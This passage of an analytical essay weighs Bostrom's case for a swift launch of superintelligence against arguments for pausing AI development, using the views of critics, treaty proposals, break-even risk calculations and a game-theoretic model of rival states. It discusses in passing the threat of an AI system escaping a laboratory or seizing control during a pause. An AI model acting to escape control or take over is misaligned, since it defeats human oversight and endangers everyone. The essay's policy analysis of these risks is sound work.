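Bostrom assumes that stronger AI makes safety research more productive, which Gan does not assume in his main scenario. Bostrom gives plausible reasons for this but no measurements. He also puts the whole risk of an AI catastrophe at the moment of launch, so a system in a laboratory can't escape or seize control during the pause, though in Gan's model it can. This assumption matters a great deal for a plan to build the system quickly and then delay its launch. Bostrom does test a pause during which the ordinary death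 rate doubles, perhaps because of new weapons, and finds that the best pause is only modestly shorter.

He also adds safety tests. Suppose nobody knows whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut it by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing, rather than set a launch date in advance. These tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if the people in charge would launch despite a failed test.

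### Whether the patient has agreed

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses the operation, but most people have never agreed to let anyone risk their lives on superintelligence. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He doubts that most people would consent, because he thinks an ordinary person offered a thousand-year life at a 20% risk of human extinction would find the offer crazy.

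Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Bostrom's paper that a calculation of life-years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that analysing a choice doesn't settle who should make it, and that a patient can use such an analysis too. He argued that the young also love their parents and grandparents, who need an earlier launch. He said that the wish for the world to continue belongs in the impersonal analysis that he had put off.

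Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, criticized it more harshly, comparing its moral outlook to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He argued that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in future millennia. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

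One commenter calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the case with a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Their life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to about 6%.

It is uncertain whether people would make that sacrifice of 112 expected years, which is longer than most people live now. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked directly, didn't find extinction uniquely bad. But Habryka seems right that indifference is a much stronger assumption than weak concern, and the short waits depend on assuming indifference.

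Several critics also worried about how people would use the paper. Häggström calls it a "motte-and-bailey", meaning that Bostrom can advance a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy, but he also writes unconditionally that surgery is the appropriate analogy, which is true only for someone who gives no weight to future generations. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

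### Worse outcomes and other cures

Bostrom's model has only two outcomes, a long, good life or death. A commenter pointed out that a launch could also leave people in permanent servitude, for instance if the AI obeyed a few powerful owners who faced no resistance. That possibility would sharply lower the 97% limit. Suppose, for illustration, that a launch might also lead to 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years are good. Launching would then beat never launching only if the good outcome were at least three percentage points more likely than the terrible one, however small the chance of extinction.

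Bostrom mentions that a misaligned superintelligence (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) might not kill everyone. People could then in theory tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction, but only if the survivors' lives were worth living.

Other critics asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. One complained that Bostrom tries eight scenarios for safety progress but never estimates the chance that medicine will slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom does write that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time, since most of them could expect to be alive then. The notes in *Superintelligence 27* similarly argued in 2015 that once people have even a modest chance of greatly extended lives, those with a person-affecting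 view should be careful about trading safety for speed.

Cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, could have the same effect. A commenter observed that if a small chance of a very long life is worth so much, cryonics is an excellent bet too, and a failed attempt doesn't kill anyone else. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would make it best to wait longer. He thought existing preservation methods might already work, but hardly anyone signs up for them, and progress against ageing has been slow. He added that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly.

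## What the argument supports in the debate over pausing AI

Few people who argue about pausing AI rely on Bostrom's 2003 argument. Supporters of a pause mostly point to the danger AI poses to people alive now. Many opponents also appeal to people alive now, but cite disease and ageing. The long-run future comes up less often, and one recent essay uses it as a reason not to pause.

### The case for restraint

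In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) count more than 30,000 signatories in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. The main concerns raised in the letter were propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control over AI, and competition that tempts labs to cut corners on safety.

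The institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets no end date. Its signatories want governments to prohibit work on superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The dangers they list include extinction, lost freedoms and economic obsolescence. Neither text contains an argument from the number of future lives.

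A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed, and monitor those above 10²². Inspectors would watch large collections of AI chips, and research towards superintelligence would be illegal. The halt might last decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

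Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because societies take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This comparison doesn't depend on counting future generations either, since the death of everyone alive today would be millions of times more deaths than a disaster that kills a few thousand people.

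Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, made a more urgent case in November 2026. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. By Patel's summary, he wants labs to pause algorithmic progress (improvements in the methods for building AI) until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that he wants methods of controlling AI to be ready first.

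Christiano's reason for an early stop conflicts with Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Christiano thinks a lab that built the system and then held it back would have a good chance of having it stolen, and could then no longer slow down even if it saw something going wrong.

### The case for speed

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued the opposite in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is a form of murder.

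Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes a more careful version of the argument. He thinks policy should usually serve the billions of people who are alive today or soon will be, and that a pause would gravely harm them by delaying medical progress. He admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong essay of 30 November, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than the "moderate existential risk" of building it now, and that a pause now would probably mean it is never built. Of the arguments for speed, this is the closest to Bostrom's concern with humanity's lost potential, although the essay also repeats the point that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence.

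People can acknowledge that delaying AI would mean more deaths without wanting maximum speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up, though he opposes a full pause.

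### Weighing deaths against extinction

Someone who accepts Bostrom's 2003 argument can grant all the deaths that accelerationists attribute to delay. Suppose superintelligence would immediately prevent every death, so that a year's delay means 62 million people die who would have been saved. Bostrom cautiously estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live even if humanity never leaves Earth. The delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about six in a billion, which is 62 million divided by 10¹⁶. A reader who gives humanity only one chance in a thousand of lasting that long would need a reduction of six in a million, which is still tiny.

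Barnett knows this reasoning and treats it as grounds for rejecting the impersonal view. He argues that if 10²³ possible people count, the billions who actually exist become negligible, which he finds morally ghastly. A better estimate of the future population wouldn't change his mind, because he objects to letting possible people outweigh actual ones at all.

The LessWrong essay *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* makes the fair point that the choice depends "enormously" on how much someone cares about people who don't yet exist. The size of the risk also matters, even to Barnett. About 0.76% of the people alive today die each year. If a successful launch would give each survivor a very long life, each death loses roughly as much as any other, and a year's delay is worthwhile for present people if it cuts the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.8 percentage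 points. That threshold is much higher than six in a billion, but a pause could meet it if the risk is anywhere near Christiano's estimate and researchers use the time well. So even on the person-affecting view, the deaths during a delay are not enough to show that delay is wrong.

Andreessen's use of the word "murder" raises a separate question of blame. One of Barnett's critics argued that the disease kills the patient, and that a regulator who slows research only fails to help. Barnett replied that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head does harm the patient. The distinction doesn't change how many people die, but it may affect how much justification a government needs to impose a pause.

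In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument that sick and dying people need advanced AI soon. They write that nobody has asked these patients whether they want to put their families in danger for the chance of a cure. They also think brain preservation gives a dying person better odds than a superintelligence nobody can control.

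### A temporary pause and a permanent ban

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so never building superintelligence would also be one if superintelligence is the only realistic way to settle space or to end other dangers. A permanent ban could lose most of a very long future, compared with the few years lost to a pause. The 2003 argument can therefore be used to support a pause and to oppose a permanent ban.

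It is uncertain whether a permanent ban would be that bad. A civilisation that gave up superintelligence but kept the rest of its science might still reach other stars, only later, and Bostrom thinks arriving later would lose little value. The ban would be a catastrophe only if humanity could not reach them without superintelligence, or would take so long that something else destroyed it first.

A simple test shows how much risk of permanent loss a pause can carry. Suppose, for illustration, that it would cut launch risk from 20% to 10%. Let x be the chance that pausing itself causes a permanent loss, because the world never resumes development, another catastrophe happens during the wait, or the enforcers create a lasting tyranny. The pause is worthwhile if

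(1 − x) × 90% > 80%, which gives x < 11.1%.

The limit on x falls quickly if the pause reduces launch risk by less. If the risk drops only from 20% to 19%, x has to stay below about 1.2%.

Over a decade, a background existential risk of 0.1% a year would use up about one of the 11 points. For someone who counts only people alive today, ordinary deaths at a rate of 0.9% a year would use up nearly nine more. The same pause could therefore be only barely worthwhile on this view but clearly worthwhile on the impersonal one.

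People disagree widely about how likely a pause is to become permanent. Wolajacy thinks AI progress depends on continued investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest. After that, only gradual improvements in computer chips would drive progress. By itself, this is a reason to expect a long delay rather than a permanent one, since cheaper chips would keep making it easier to start again. A delay of decades would be terrible for many people alive today, but it would hardly matter on the impersonal view unless some other catastrophe came first.

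Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent through procrastination, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. The same could happen even if nobody changes their mind, as long as those in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, because each generation will have its own reasons for delay. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but worries about cases where a single dominant country or an international body controls the timing.

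In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace says she thinks an extremely long halt is unlikely. She compares worrying about it to being on fire and refusing water in case you can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it forever. Grace doesn't give a number, but her view is compatible with the break-even test. A reader could take the risk of a permanent halt seriously, put it at 5%, and still favour a pause that cut the launch risk from 20% to 10%.

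In a November 2026 interview with Andreessen's firm, Bostrom said that his view of the risks had not changed. He also said that any delay should last no longer than necessary, and that people should keep the ability to pause but beware of permanent stagnation. Having the ability to pause is different from pausing now. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) calls this ability "capability restraint" and treats it as one of three things that make AI development safer, along with progress in safety research and good estimates of the risk.

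### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Some would raise the very launch risk that the pause is meant to lower:

- Development could go underground or move to less careful countries.
- An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research.
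- Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends.

Other harms are political. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If campaigners demand a pause and don't get one, and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to them. AI companies may unite to defend themselves and push safety researchers aside. Governments may adopt rules that create paperwork without reducing serious risks. Bostrom allows that a failed campaign could also help, for example by making funding for safety research look like an acceptable compromise.

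Patel's introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, includes the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." The best reply is Christiano's warning about theft. If labs can't safely hold back a finished system, it may be too late to stop by the time everyone understands the danger.

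Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to avoid several of the other problems. It restricts research as well as large training runs, which limits the jump in AI capabilities when the halt ends, and it tracks chips so that work can't easily move elsewhere. They admit that it would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, and that it creates some openings for authoritarian rule. They think the present course creates more such openings, because powerful AI would itself help governments with surveillance and repression. This judgement is plausible, but it compares two futures that nobody has observed.

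The risks of a pause also depend on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one lab stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if others don't follow. This would give the lab a chance to start a wider pause without committing itself to falling behind permanently.

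A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more risk of militarisation and bureaucracy. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence itself than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Governments could instead allow development once it meets safety standards, though he doubts they could write precise enough criteria.

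An international prohibition with good inspections would leave less room for secret military projects. It would also be the hardest kind of pause to end, since no country could keep developing AI and put pressure on the others. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal, such as the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

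The table applies the break-even test to all three. The lengths are illustrative, and launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Who pauses | Length | Launch risk afterwards | Chance of permanent loss that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 3 months | 19.5% | 0.6% |
| One government | 3 years | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| All major countries | 20 years | 2.4% | 18% |

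A short pause by one company achieves little at this rate of progress, but it is very unlikely to last forever. If Bostrom is right that safety research speeds up once the system exists, a pause of a few months at that stage could achieve much more. The argument supports the international pause even at a far higher chance of permanent loss. This matters because the enforcement that makes the pause work also makes it hard to leave.

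### Whether rivals would agree to stop

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. The usual form of this objection is that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues test it with a model of two rival states. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe, while one that pauses adds no risk but becomes less likely to win. Winning safely is worth 1, and C is the cost of losing control on the same scale. The model has four possible results:

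- Both states fear catastrophe so much that they pause.
- Both race, because they fear the other's victory more than catastrophe. This happens most easily when they are level.
- Each prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to.
- The leader pauses, and the state behind races in the hope of overtaking.

In a simplified calculation, whether a joint pause can hold depends on how likely and how bad each state thinks a catastrophic loss of control would be, and on how much the loser of the race would still gain. Suppose two equal rivals have both paused, and breaking the agreement would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 90% but create a 15% chance of catastrophe. If winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −C, then breaking the agreement is worth 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15 × C and keeping it is worth 0.5. A state therefore has selfish reasons to keep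 its word if C is above about 1.8, meaning it thinks catastrophe would be nearly twice as bad as winning would be good. The threshold falls to about 0.9 if the loser would still enjoy 30% of the benefits. If the loser gets nothing but leaders think the chance of catastrophe is only 5%, the threshold rises to about 7.

A moratorium therefore requires governments to believe in the danger, but not to care about future generations or even one another's citizens. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is spreading, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Public opinion is weak evidence of what leaders in Washington and Beijing would do in a crisis, and two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published both calls for restraint. The model also leaves out deaths during the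 wait and the chance that a pause never ends, so it can help explain when a moratorium would be stable, but not whether the world would be better off with one.

Diplomacy can help most in the third result, where each side would stop if it trusted the other. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts, but they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty may be necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sets out the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as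 it could without losing.
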